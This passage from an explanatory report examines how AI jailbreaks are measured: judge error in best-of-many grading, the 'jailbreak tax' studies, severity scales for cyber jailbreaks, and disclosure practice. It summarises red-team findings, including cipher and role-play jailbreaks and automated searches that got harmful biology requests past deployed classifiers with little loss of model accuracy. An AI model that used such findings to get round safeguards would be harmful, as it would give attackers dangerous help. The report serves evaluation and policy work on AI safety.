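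Best-of-many tests also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues compared two ways of picking the best answer. In one, a separate scorer picked an answer and the judge graded only that one. In the other, the judge graded every answer, and a request counted as broken if the judge flagged any of them. Suppose the judge in the second method wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent. After grading 100 harmless answers to the same request, it has a 63% chance of recording a jailbreak that never happened.

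At-least-one rates also depend on the list of attacks. Adding an attack can raise the rate but never lower it, so a rate over seven attacks is not comparable with one over four. Results on deployed models are not comparable either when they use different measures. Gray Swan's tracker reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the model, whereas UK AISI reports the hours an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak. A model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

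### Is the jailbroken answer any use?

A judge can correctly label an answer harmful even if the instructions in it don't work. Testing instructions for a weapon would be dangerous and usually illegal, so researchers test jailbroken models on questions with known answers instead.

In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse harmless subjects, such as mathematics, then used jailbreaks to get answers and graded them. The jailbroken models were often less accurate than the same models without the artificial refusals. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%. They called this loss the jailbreak tax. It suggests that attack success rates overstate the danger, since an attacker who gets past a refusal may receive a worse answer.

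In May 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reached a different conclusion about stronger models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, by applying 28 jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had developed them against deployed safeguards. Nineteen disguised the text with a cipher, and the other nine used methods such as role-play or adversarial suffixes.

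Jailbreaks reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy by an average of 33.1% (20.4 percentage points) across jailbreaks and benchmarks. The average reduction for Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, was 7.7% (7.1 percentage points). Jailbroken Opus 4.6 was more accurate on every benchmark than Sonnet 4.5 was without a jailbreak.

The two results are compatible, partly because the 92% describes the worst case, while the figures for Claude are averages over many jailbreaks. The models also differed in strength, which matters because a model has to decode a disguised question before it can answer it. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three models and found that decoding success correlated with answer accuracy (0.79). Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that defeated Haiku 4.5. Jailbreaks without ciphers only slightly reduced the performance of models above Haiku.

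The newer study also gave the attacker more help. For each jailbreak and benchmark pair, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for the answer, such as requesting step-by-step reasoning, and kept the highest score. No single way was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks, so testing only one would have exaggerated the tax. This choice is reasonable because a real attacker could do the same tuning.

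Even the 7.7% average may overstate how much accuracy a skilled attacker loses, because such an attacker would pick the jailbreak that reduces it least. Zhu and colleagues repeated UK AISI's automated search against Anthropic's deployed classifiers. The resulting prompts reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by about 2% and got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past the latest classifier on three models. Some elaborate ciphers also got past it more than half the time, but they lowered the model's accuracy by about a third. The 92% to 100% figure is not an ASR, because an exchange can get past the classifier without containing useful help.

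Jailbreaks still reduce models' performance on some tasks. Across all the models, the loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which demands the most reasoning, and 12.0% on a biology test that mainly requires recall. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, several jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%. Answering a multiple-choice biology question may also be easier than writing a complete protocol. The evidence is therefore strongest for short technical questions and weakest for long projects such as a cyberattack.

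Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers who argue that a model is safe not rely on jailbreaks making it less capable. The recommendation is credible, particularly because Anthropic would have benefited from the opposite finding.

### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

An ASR counts a jailbreak that gets a model to find a well-known bug the same as one that gets it to find a bug nobody else could. In July 2026, after the two sides in the Fable 5 dispute disagreed about how serious a bypass was, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that scores a jailbreak on four axes.

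| Axis | What it measures | What raises or lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | Highest if the output is as good as an expert's or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack the technique works on | Zero if it works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work turns the technique into a real attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
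| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Highest if it is already public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. Reviewers can raise the final level if the scores seem too low for the danger, but they cannot lower it. According to SecurityBrief UK, one of Anthropic's examples of a CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

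How much capability an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have helped an attacker a great deal, but finding it today would not help because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

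This makes sense as a measure of added harm, but if several developers release models with weak safeguards, the same failure in a well-defended model is rated less severe, even though its safeguards have failed just as badly. The scale therefore cannot replace a measure of robustness. Adding up the scores also lets one axis offset another, so a dangerous technique that is hard to find may score no higher than a mediocre one that is already public. Reviewers can raise a level to correct for this, but they may choose not to.

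The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes. Reports from different companies would be easier to compare if they all applied the system in the same way.

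The company that grades a jailbreak is usually the one whose model failed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object that developers often use unpublished criteria and have an incentive to play down what they find. One company may put a flaw in its top category while another considers it barely important. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the CJS scale and want other developers to adopt common scales for cyber and other catastrophic risks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and so has both considerable experience and a considerable stake in the issue.

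A lack of published jailbreaks is weak evidence that nobody has found any, partly because confidentiality agreements restrict what researchers can publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic forbid participants in their bug bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from disclosing findings without permission. Anthropic's rule covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed, though its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets researchers publish after agreeing a date with the company. Other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

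Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. In the longer term, they propose a clearing house that would grade reports, alert every affected company and publish how often each model fails and how long repairs take. The think tank CNAS (2026) proposes that the US government take a central role in collecting reports and judging their severity. The clearing house or the government would need access to the developers' logs in disputed cases.
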